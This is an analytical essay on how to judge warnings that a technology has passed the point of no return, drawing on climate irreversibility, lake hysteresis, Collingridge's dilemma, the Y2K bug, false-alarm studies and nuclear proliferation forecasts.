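# The track record of warnings that a technology has passed the point of no return

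## What does it mean to say that a technology has passed the point of no return?

To warn that a technology has passed the point of no return is to claim that people can no longer undo its spread or its effects. Writers have issued such warnings about factory machinery, nuclear weapons, genetically altered organisms, the internet, the burning of fossil fuels and artificial intelligence. They use nearly the same phrases for each technology but mean very different things by them, sometimes within a single text.

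An early warning about machines in general appeared on 13 June 1863 in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* was a letter signed "Cellarius" and written by Samuel Butler, later the author of the satirical novel *Erewhon*. It described machinery as a new kingdom of life, evolving far faster than animals, which would over the ages reduce human beings to the position that horses and dogs hold now. Butler proposed that people destroy every machine immediately. He added that if anyone called this impossible, that "at once proves that the mischief is already done".

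The letter is half a joke, but its whole argument depends on the word "impossible", which could mean several things. It could mean that people were unable to destroy the machines even if everyone wanted to, though Butler's own observation that machines still depended on people to build and repair them counts against this. It could mean that people could destroy them only by giving up food, transport and wages on a scale that no country would accept, or that some countries would accept this but could not bind the rest. It could mean that people were content as they were, "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", in which case the obstacle was a preference, and preferences change. Or it could mean that the destruction would not last, because engineers would remember how to build the machines again. A refusal to destroy the machines is consistent with all of these readings, and also with a society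 that has weighed the matter and likes its machines, so Butler's proof cannot distinguish inability from unwillingness.

### Irreversible for how long, and for whom

Climate scientists have had to define irreversibility more exactly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does so in the glossary to its special report on the ocean and the planet's ice. The *SROCC Annex I Glossary* (2022) defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery would take "significantly longer" than the system took to reach that state. Suppose a forest burns down in one day and takes eighty years to grow back, about 29,000 times as long. The loss is irreversible for a family choosing a house beside the forest, whose time scale is ten or twenty years, but temporary for a park service that plans across three centuries.

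The claim therefore has to include the time scale, or different findings will look the same. The IPCC usually includes it. The period of interest for its special report as a whole is hundreds to thousands of years, but the same glossary describes one mechanism by which glaciers retreat as irreversible "on the decadal to centennial time scale". In the summary of its 2021 assessment, the IPCC called the loss of carbon from thawed permafrost irreversible at centennial time scales, and changes in ocean temperature irreversible over centuries to millennia.

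To apply to technologies, this definition also needs to specify who would restore the earlier state and at what cost. It covers only recovery "due to natural processes". The IPCC's earlier Fifth Assessment Report used the same wording, quoted in The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014), and concluded that most aspects of climate change from carbon dioxide are irreversible because the gas stays in the air so long. That conclusion leaves open what people might achieve by removing the gas. Under the IPCC's definition, a broken window is irreversible because it never mends itself, even though a glazier can replace it in a morning. For a technology, a change is irreversible if a stated actor cannot restore the earlier state within a stated time and at a stated cost. The point of no return is the moment after which a change becomes irreversible in that sense. Recovery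 time is how long restoration takes once somebody makes a serious attempt. Analysts of nuclear disarmament similarly measure irreversibility by the time and cost of rearming.

The word "irreversible" excludes nothing unless its meaning is limited. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. One narrower definition he described comes from environmental economics, where irreversibility matters because it destroys "option value", the value of being able to decide later, when people know more. On that view, the question to ask about a technology is which future choices it removes.

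### The lake that does not clear

Some systems are hard to reverse, regardless of speed, because they recover at a different threshold from the one at which they changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lake is gaining phosphorus, a nutrient that washes in from farms and sewage works. The water stays clear up to 99 units and turns murky at 100. The town then cuts phosphorus back to 99, and later to 70, but the water stays murky until phosphorus falls below 50. At 70 units, then, the lake can be clear or murky, depending on its history. Holding phosphorus at 99 would have kept the water clear, but once it has turned murky, clearing it means cutting phosphorus from 100 to 49.

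Ecologists use the term hysteresis for a change that reverses only after people push its cause back well below the level that triggered it. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) explains how this arises in shallow lakes. Water plants need clear water, and they keep it clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the mud and sheltering the tiny grazing animals that eat algae. Once the water is too dark for the plants, they die. Fish then eat the grazers and stir up the mud as they feed, which keeps the water too dark for the plants to return.

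Scheffer and colleagues also gave a minimal model:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·f(x), where f(x) = xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the unwanted property, the amount of nutrients held in algae that cloud the water; a is the nutrient load from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r is the strength of recycling within the lake. The function f stays near zero until x approaches a threshold h, then climbs towards one, and a larger p makes the climb steeper. With no recycling (r = 0), the lake settles at x = a/b, so halving the load halves x and the lake can recover. Two stable states can exist for the same load only if the steepest slope of r·f(x) is greater than b, which means that at some value of x, a small increase in x raises recycling by more than it raises losses.

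*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) reports that plants in Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, vanished in the late 1960s at phosphorus levels above 0.20 milligrams per litre and came back only below 0.10. Managers cut the phosphorus load by about two thirds in 1979. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up the mud. Lake-wide clear water returned in 1996, about seventeen years after the cut, once commercial fishing had removed much of the bream. It would have been wrong to declare the lake past saving in 1985, even with good data, or to promise that phosphorus cuts alone would restore it.

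Researchers disagree about how common such lakes are. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign of two alternative states. When they averaged five years of data, nutrients accounted for more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, the pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds. This conflicts less with the Lake Veluwe result than it seems to, since the algae there also declined with the phosphorus, while the mud lagged. Still, shallow lakes were the textbook example of hysteresis, and if it is doubtful there, anyone who claims it for an economy or a computer network should give evidence that the particular system has it. Even where hysteresis exists, it makes reversal harder than prevention, but not necessarily impossible.

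### Four claims that warnings run together

People who say that a technology cannot be undone often also say that its harm is very large, that nobody is directing it, and that people cannot unlearn what they now know. All four claims can be true of one technology, but none implies the others.

Many permanent changes do no harm. NASA launched the probe Voyager 1 in 1977, and its departure is harmless but irreversible, because nobody has the means to retrieve it within any sensible limit of time and cost.

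Great harm can be reversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on technology regulation, gives estimates of American deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power stations. These fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, which the article attributes to tighter controls. The deaths themselves were permanent, but the yearly toll fell by 44% in six years, so a warning in 2004 that the country was stuck with it would have been mistaken. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) distinguishes irreversible harm from catastrophic harm because they call for different precautions. It recommends paying to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later when the size of that harm is unknown, and taking special measures against catastrophe that are aimed at the worst case.

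In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) collected two centuries of statements that technology develops independently of human direction. He also recorded an objection from Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, who held that men may be captives "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons distracts from finding out who decides. The objection has force where a small number of people do decide. But some processes really have no one directing them, and they need not be dangerous. Winner's own example is the word "technology", which in a Webster's dictionary of 1909 meant the science of the industrial arts and by 1961 covered all the means by which a people supplies itself with material goods. No one chose that change and no one could now reverse it, but it caused nothing worse than some muddled conversation. No one set out to cloud Lake Veluwe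 either, and the phosphorus came from many sewage works and farm streams, but managers later took control of that problem. Definitions of loss of control of AI, a state in which people cannot direct, correct or stop a system, differ on how lasting that state must be.

The harmful use of leaded petrol proved reversible even though chemists still know how to make the additive. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, describe how the fuel spread from the United States to the rest of the world after 1925 and how countries phased it out from the 1970s onwards. This was possible because making and selling leaded petrol takes refineries, pumps and customers, all of which governments can regulate. "The genie is out of the bottle" is therefore a complete argument only for a technology that needs little besides knowledge.

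### Already, by a date, or if

Warnings also differ in when they place the point of no return. A claim of passage is a claim that people have already crossed it. Butler's "already done" is one, and Winner quotes two more from the twentieth century. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that the spread of technical civilization "has gone far beyond any control through human forces", and the philosopher Martin Heidegger wrote that the forces of technology had long since moved beyond man's will. Neither man named a change that someone had tried and failed to reverse.

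A deadline claim is a prediction that a technology will pass the point of no return unless people do a certain thing by a given date. Butler wrote that the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time", but he gave no date by which the prediction could be proved wrong. If he had written that unless Parliament scrapped the steam engines by 1870 no later Parliament would be able to, the claim would have been as far-fetched as the rest of his letter, but a reader in 1871 could have tested it by asking whether Parliament was still able to scrap them.

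A conditional warning is about an act that people could not undo, and does not predict whether or when they will do it. At the Nuremberg trial Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said that a new great war would end in the destruction of human culture and civilization. Speer had his own reasons for blaming technology, but his warning was conditional, so the absence of such a war does not count against it. The IPCC's sentence on permafrost is also conditional, but with stated limits: if the ground thaws and the carbon escapes, the loss will last for centuries.

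Speakers shift between these forms, usually towards the strongest. "If we release it we cannot recall it" becomes "we must act by next year", and then "it is too late". Even excellent evidence for the conditional warning does not support the claim that the point of no return has passed unless someone also shows that the technology has been released and that recalling it is now impossible within some stated limit.

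### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave a well-known explanation of why people so often warn that control of a technology has been lost but so rarely agree on when. In a 1980 book, he argued that people can still control a technology in its early years but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, firms have sunk capital into the technology, workers have trained for it, and other systems depend on it. Collingridge called this condition entrenchment, and it can reinforce itself. For example, energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to match, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows,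 which makes the forecast look sound.

Collingridge's dilemma makes warnings common because every new technology has an early period when a warning could do the most good and nobody can refute it. Later, when the harms are plain and change is expensive, it is easy to say "too late" and mean "very expensive". Collingridge himself described late change as costly and slow, which does not mean impossible.

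Timing is harder still to determine, because entrenchment grows gradually. Suppose, again with invented figures, that withdrawing a technology would cost 1 million dollars in the year of its launch and that the cost doubles every two years. A city that can spend 10 million dollars would reach the point of no return in the seventh year, while a national government that can spend 1 billion would reach it after almost twenty years. Two observers who agree on every fact about this technology could therefore both be correct in placing the point thirteen years apart, if one is thinking of the city and the other of the national government. They could not resolve their disagreement without naming the actor they have in mind.

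Societies have controlled technology better than the strongest version of the dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to several decades in which industrial democracies reduced old environmental harms and limited new ones. This was possible partly because a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and chemists know what combustion gives off. Leaded petrol fits the dilemma badly for the same reason. The Romans knew that lead was poisonous, and many experts warned of the danger at an American hearing in 1925, so ignorance does not explain why control was delayed for half a century.

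Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. He looked for properties that make mistakes expensive to correct, such as long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he preferred technologies without them. People can inspect most of these properties before anyone knows what the harms will be. A warning that a technology will be hard to withdraw can therefore rest on better evidence than a warning that it will do damage, although the two are usually made together. According to the law review article, regulators who lag behind and then catch up succeed only where the natural system does not collapse in the meantime. Where there is hysteresis, the years of delay may carry the lake past 100.

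## How can a warning be judged afterwards, and what does a false alarm prove?

Comparing warnings about nuclear weapons, released organisms, the internet, the climate and AI means asking the same questions of each one, and answering them before looking at what happened. Six entries are enough:

- who gave the warning
- what change was to become irreversible
- what threshold would mark the point of no return
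- when people would cross it
- who would then be unable to reverse the change, within what time and at what cost
- what observation would have counted against the claim

The last entry, the test for judging the warning, has to come from the warning's original wording. If people choose the test decades later, critics and admirers can each pick one that gives the result they want. Butler's 1863 letter contains no such test, so its entry would have to stay blank.

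Once the record is complete, the warning gets one of five verdicts:

- Borne out: the change happened as stated, and the people named could not reverse it within the stated limits.
- Wrong: the change did not happen even though nobody did anything that would have prevented it, or it happened and people reversed it within those limits.
- Averted: the warning did not come true, and there is evidence that action prompted by the warning was the reason.
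- Undecided: the date has not arrived, or the evidence does not settle which of the other verdicts is right.
- Uncheckable: no possible observation, made by a known date, would have shown the warning to be wrong.

The verdict "averted" needs the most care, because everyone who worked to prevent a disaster has a reason to believe one was coming. If nobody performs the act a conditional warning describes, the warning stays undecided unless an experiment or a similar act elsewhere tests it. One speech can contain several claims that deserve different verdicts.

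### The year-2000 bug

In the 1960s and 1970s programmers saved scarce computer storage by writing years with two digits. A program that read 00 as 1900 might treat a new credit card as long expired, get people's ages wrong or simply stop. During the 1990s, consultants, officials and journalists warned that a great many systems would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts spending on the problem by governments and firms in the United States at an estimated 100 billion dollars. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) puts the worldwide total at very roughly 300 to 500 billion. There was no serious disruption when the date changed.

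The people who gave these warnings made different claims. In June 1998 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said he did not know whether the bug would be "a bump in the road" or the trigger of a worldwide recession, in a statement reprinted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999). Nobody can check that statement afterwards, because it fits both outcomes and everything in between. According to Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in essential systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, which people could check by counting the failures. The warnings closest to a claim of irreversibility concerned the chips embedded in lifts, aircraft and industrial plant. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) explains that nobody could have repaired those chips without scrapping much of the physical equipment of modern society.

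The best evidence for a verdict of "averted" comes from tests in which engineers set clocks forward. Thomas, who ran the work on the bug at the consulting firm Deloitte, describes several. In 1998 the computers at a Swedish nuclear plant failed to recognise the new date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler assembly plant the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. About a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999, and Visa asked its banks to stop issuing such cards until the terminals worked. The verdict is secure for these systems because the warning prompted tests that exposed the failures while operators still had time to correct them.

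Quiggin argues that the Y2K warnings were wrong because people who did little to prepare fared well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools made no preparations, yet few of them had any trouble. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and the consultants Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999. Since no critical system failed that year, Quiggin argues, the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures.

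Defenders of the repairs reply that late starters benefited from other people's work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, reported that the cost of repairing a line of business code had fallen from one or two dollars in 1996 to a few cents, and that early testers had shown everyone else where the serious faults were. Italy also did some of the work itself. According to figures that Thomas reproduces, its 1999 spending was 97 dollars per telephone line, about half the American figure of 195. But by the same measure Sweden spent 318 dollars and Bulgaria 2, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center saw no significant difference in how late and early starters fared. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and copy as well. It probably could have for many of its smaller systems, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed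 the cheap tools.

One test at the food company Kraft gives some support to both sides. According to Thomas, Kraft's engineers checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates in some way and that 4% of those, about three, had faults. A sceptic can point out that more than 99% of the controllers were sound. The engineers can reply that Kraft classed all of them as critical, and that nobody could have known which three were faulty without checking.

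The evidence about what went wrong is also poor. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Most of the witnesses also had a stake in the answer. Thomas had sold repairs, the committee was assessing a campaign it had encouraged, and Quiggin had publicly called the scare overblown before the date.

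The warnings about the Y2K bug therefore have to be judged separately. The warning that embedded chips would cause lasting collapse was wrong. According to the Senate committee, forecasters in late 1998 expected 2–3% of the chips to fail, but by the end of 1999 testers were predicting 0.001%. The first estimate was therefore at least 2,000 times too high, and repairs can't explain an error that large. The broader claim, that whole countries would have suffered serious disruption without the repairs, is undecided. The International Y2K Cooperation Center conceded that nobody will ever know the full extent of the threat, and twenty-five years later Quiggin, in *Y2K*, agreed that the issue would never be resolved. A government could have learned a good deal in 1999 by leaving a random sample of its minor office systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

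Most of the failures that did occur were fixed quickly. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at six American airports, and technicians had the last of them working again in just over two hours. But Thomas also describes a pathology program that miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, which gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Some with high-risk pregnancies were told they needed no further tests. Programmers could correct the software, but some of the babies had been born by then.

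### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

One disputed case is weak evidence of how often warnings are false. The best-known attempt to count false alarms is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a 2007 journal study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner. Hansen and Tickner retold it for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The three researchers wanted to test the complaint that precaution leads governments to regulate risks that do not exist. They defined a regulatory false positive as a case in which regulators suspected a risk and took measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They took the phrase from an IPCC scale, where it means 67–95%.

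The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive. Most of the cases came from a handful of works, several by critics of regulation. For each case, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then journal articles. If the reviews disagreed and there was no explanation for the disagreement that most scientists accepted, the case did not count as a false positive.

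| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The four remaining false alarms were all American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a leaf blight to ruin the crop again, but the blight returned and did far less damage. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The Food and Drug Administration delayed approving food irradiation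 for years, and later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false positives is misplaced.

Hansen and Tickner's evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Their definition makes it hard for any case to qualify as a false positive, because scientists seldom establish that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If half of the 32 open cases turn out to be harmless activities that governments had regulated, the number of false positives will rise from four to twenty. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) also objected that the study's "real risk" category included some highly uncertain risks, for instance because the study treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. Hansen and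 Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

A study of regulators can reasonably leave out alarms that led to no regulation, but a study of warnings should count them. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it did harm because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. It is missing from the four false alarms only because health agencies refused to act on it. If all eleven unregulated alarms were baseless, there would be fifteen false alarms and 28 real risks, though it is doubtful that the alarm about asbestos in hair dryers was baseless.

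Hansen and Tickner suggest that they found so few false alarms because regulators demand strong evidence and move slowly, so they seldom act on a weak suspicion. A more precautionary regulator would therefore make more such mistakes, but the study cannot show how many more. The researchers started with cases that somebody had already called false alarms and never counted the warnings that nobody disputed, so four out of 88 does not mean that about 5% of warnings are false.

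The study is also about harm in general, so it includes cases such as saccharin labels and extra maize that have nothing to do with a point of no return. A regulator can remove a label, for example. *Twelve late lessons*, in an earlier European Environment Agency volume, treated irreversibility separately. Chemists knew from the start that the industrial chemicals called polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) were long-lasting and spread widely, so they could have deduced that any problem would take many years to go away.

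### The case that panics recur

Thierer (2013), a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues the opposite side in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*. He defines a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, especially one that young people use. Dime novels, comic books, films, music and video games each provoked one. He says these panics depend on threat inflation, a term from foreign policy studies for attempts by elites to arouse more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He sees no evidence that the internet has caused society more trouble than earlier technologies did, and he prefers education and gradual adaptation to rules made in advance.

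Such alarms do recur, and anyone who hears a new one about children and screens should take that into account. But nearly all of Thierer's examples concern morals, privacy or security, and few of the people who raised those alarms said that the change could not be undone. He reconstructs the argument about cyber-attacks as claiming that "eventually one will be catastrophic". That claim is flawed because it gives no date and so cannot be checked, but this does not make it false. He also treats appeals to fear as fallacies. In the pattern he describes, someone argues that an act will have a terrible result, so you should not do it. That is good reasoning if the act really will have that result, as with the warning label on a bottle of bleach. To show that someone has inflated a threat, a critic has to know how large the threat really is, and so has to do the same work as the person who gave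 the warning.

Both sides need a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. People worried about AI have called for a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would bring catastrophe. They want it to record whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the argument could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Nobody appears to have built one for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) has twelve entries, from the reactor accident at Three Mile Island to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, with notes on the harm done and the policies that followed. But most of these are events that alarmed people, rather than predictions that can be scored. Narrower collections exist, such as Rode and Fischbeck's list of climate predictions and several sets of forecasts about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

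### Which warnings people remember

Even a careful compiler would work from a distorted record. People retell failed warnings as jokes, because they are short and funny and make the teller feel sensible, but tend to forget warnings that were heeded, because a reactor that keeps running is not news. The year-2000 bug shows both effects. Thomas complains that people now cite it as a reason to ignore experts on climate change, while few remember the Swedish test. He also admits that some people exaggerated the threat, partly to get attention for repairs that he considers necessary. The exaggeration may have worked in 1998, but it left people somewhat less willing to trust later warnings.

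A further problem with forecasts of human extinction is that nobody would be alive to record a correct one. Suppose 1,000 planets each had one forecast that their inhabitants would destroy themselves by a certain date, and 100 of those forecasts were right. Historians on the other 900 planets would find that their own forecast was wrong. They would find the same if all 1,000 forecasts had been wrong, so they could not use their false alarm to work out which situation they were in. This applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. A failed forecast of famine or of a ruined lake does count against the forecaster, because people would have been there to see it come true.

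### How much a false alarm should lower belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let T mean that a technology really will do irreversible harm, F that it will not, and W that somebody prominent warns that it will. Then:

P(T | W) = P(W | T)·P(T) / [P(W | T)·P(T) + P(W | F)·P(F)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of new technologies will do such harm, and that warnings are given about 90% of the harmful technologies and 30% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, 50 are harmful and 45 of those draw a warning. Of the 950 harmless ones, 285 also draw a warning. So 45 of the 330 technologies with a warning are harmful, or about 14%. A warning nearly triples the probability of harm, but about six in seven warnings are false alarms.

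Suppose that people are more easily alarmed and that 60% of harmless technologies draw a warning. There would then be 570 false alarms and 45 true ones, so the probability that a technology is harmful, given a warning, would be about 7%. If 90% of harmless technologies drew a warning, the same share as harmful ones, a warning would carry no information and the probability would stay at 5%.

However, it would not fall below 5%. A long run of false alarms can make warnings useless as evidence, but a warning would be evidence of safety only if warnings were more common for harmless technologies than for harmful ones. Someone who dismisses a warning because people always say such things still has to estimate the probability from the other evidence.

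Thierer's argument implies that the false-alarm rate is high, at least for information technology, while Hansen and Tickner's implies that it is low. Neither work measures it. The rate also varies with the kind of warning. In 1999 many people expected computers to fail on 9 September, written 9/9/99, because programmers might have made coding errors, but the day passed quietly. The engineers at the Swedish plant, by contrast, had watched their reactor shut down. It makes little sense to give both warnings the same false-alarm rate just because both were about dates in computers.

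### When to act on an unlikely warning

A warning with a 7% chance of being right can still be worth acting on. In a 1978 analysis described by the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, Page observed that the decision depends on four numbers, which are the loss from a false alarm, the loss from a missed danger and the probability of each (National Academies). In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a choice people can undo is worth more if they will know more later. This extra worth, called option value, belongs in the calculation when one of the choices is irreversible.

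Suppose that releasing a new organism this year instead of next year would bring 10 million dollars in extra benefits. A year of tests would show whether it is harmful. If it is, and people have already released it, it will do 160 million dollars of damage in later years that nobody can stop. Waiting therefore costs 10 million for certain and saves 160 million if the organism is harmful. If the probability of harm is 5%, the expected saving is 8 million, so waiting is not worth it. At 7.3%, the exact figure for the weaker warning above, the expected saving is 11.7 million, so waiting is just worth it. At 13.6%, the figure for the stronger warning, the expected saving is almost 22 million. But if people could recall the organism after the tests, before it did any damage, waiting would save nothing, and releasing it now would be better at any of these probabilities.

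The argument for delay depends on learning something in the meantime. If the tests would reveal nothing, the same reasoning would justify waiting again next year, and the lost benefits would grow. Collingridge's dilemma applies because some harms appear only when people use a technology widely.

Precaution can itself be irreversible. The National Academies point out that the case for conservative regulation assumes that people can eliminate a suspected hazard without creating significant new risks. The swine flu programme of 1976, which Hansen and Tickner describe, did create such risks. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate everyone, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution".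 The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had the injection, and by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among the vaccinated as among everyone else, and officials suspended the programme.

One member of the government's advisory committee on vaccines had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have kept both options open, whereas an injection can't be withdrawn. By some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few colleagues discussed the idea during a break and rejected it. They feared that once an epidemic had begun, many people would fall ill and some would die before the vaccine reached them.

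## Which warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons could be checked?

Old warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons are unusually easy to check, because a test explosion is hard to hide and officials wrote dated forecasts that governments have since declassified. Some forecasts predicted how many countries would get the bomb, and others whether anyone would set one off. The meaning of both kinds depended heavily on words such as "may" and "capable".

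### How long the American lead would last

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at a Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the US programme to build the atomic bomb, finished a secret report for the government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It warned that without an effective international agreement, an arms race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". Other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even.

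Franck and colleagues gave a conditional warning with dates, so people could check it. No agreement on international control followed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The prediction that secrecy would protect the United States for only a few years was correct, and the United States never regained its monopoly. The second date, for parity with the United States, was wrong. According to *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), American intelligence analysts were still describing "rough parity" in 1969 as something Moscow would seek. Franck and colleagues did not claim that an arms race, once begun, could never be stopped. They thought international control was difficult but possible, for example by rationing uranium ore.

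Better-informed people made worse forecasts, as the historian Michael Gordin describes in an essay on predictions of the Soviet bomb (Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*). In the autumn of 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave three different ranges: seven to ten years, five to twenty, and fifteen to twenty. His secret knowledge that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium seemed to justify the longer estimates. Franck and colleagues had reasoned that a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was very likely to have uranium of its own. The Soviet Union did have uranium, and although the shortage slowed its project, Stalin could force the whole economy to serve it. Groves had better data on known uranium, but the forecast depended on uranium that nobody had yet looked for.

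In September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest date for a Soviet test and mid-1953 as the most probable. Its analysts repeated that forecast five days before the test. Gordin points out that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, which kept pushing back the date when their forecast could be checked. They could repeat it in good conscience because few of them specified whether having a bomb meant knowing how to build one, running a reactor, setting off a test, or owning a stockpile and aircraft to deliver it.

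### Bombs that would certainly go off

In 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years unless countries agreed to restrict nuclear arms (Mueller, 2018, *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*). He cannot have meant test explosions, which were already common. His warning was wrong, because no nuclear weapon exploded in war or by accident between then and the end of 1970. A 1963 treaty banned tests above ground but did not limit the number of weapons, so it hardly meets Snow's condition.

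A decade without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident is weaker evidence against warnings less confident than Snow's. If the chance of such an explosion is f in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. To be 99% sure of one within ten years, Snow would have had to put the yearly chance at about 37%. Somebody who put it at 10% would have given a quiet decade about a 35% chance, so the 1960s are only weak evidence against that view. The 66 years from 1960 to 2026 are much stronger evidence, because at 10% a year the chance of getting through them without an explosion would be about one in a thousand. At 1% a year it would be about 52%.

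Mueller, a political scientist who thinks that fear of nuclear weapons has done more harm than the weapons have since 1945, lists many such failed predictions. He concludes that people have exaggerated the danger, unless humanity has been extraordinarily lucky. A third possibility is a yearly risk of around 1%, which would make a nuclear explosion more likely than not within a century, though avoiding one since 1960 would have taken no special luck. The record refutes Snow's prediction, but it can't be used to distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%.

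Two other warnings on Mueller's list were worded in ways that make them hard to prove wrong. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilization would have collapsed into barbarism, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened, but Russell had added "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", and nearly anything that prevented all three could count as unforeseeable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could be done to prevent it. He was claiming that world politics as a whole had passed the point of no return. Because he gave no date, the claim cannot be checked, and the forty-seven years since then without a nuclear war do not strictly contradict it.

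### Fifteen, twenty or twenty-five nuclear states

President Kennedy gave the best-known forecast of the spread of nuclear weapons on 21 March 1963, after a reporter raised the long failure of talks on a nuclear test ban (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He then said he could see "the possibility in the 1970s" of a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons.

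Kennedy's warning can't strictly be checked, because he described only a possibility, which could have been real even though it didn't happen. Many later writers have treated it as a prediction, and on that reading it was wrong. In 1970 there were five declared nuclear powers, or six with Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. India's 1974 test brought the total to at most seven by 1975. Kennedy had made a stronger claim as a candidate in 1960. According to Mueller, he predicted that "ten, 15, or 20" countries would have a nuclear capability by the next election. Five countries had nuclear weapons by then. But a "capability" may mean only that a country could build a bomb if it chose to, and by that standard he may not have been far wrong.

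In a secret memorandum a month before the news conference, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had given Kennedy a more specific warning that at least eight countries might become nuclear powers within ten years. Yusuf lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel had one by about 1967. India first tested one fifteen months after the ten years ended, and South Africa later built bombs and gave them up. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

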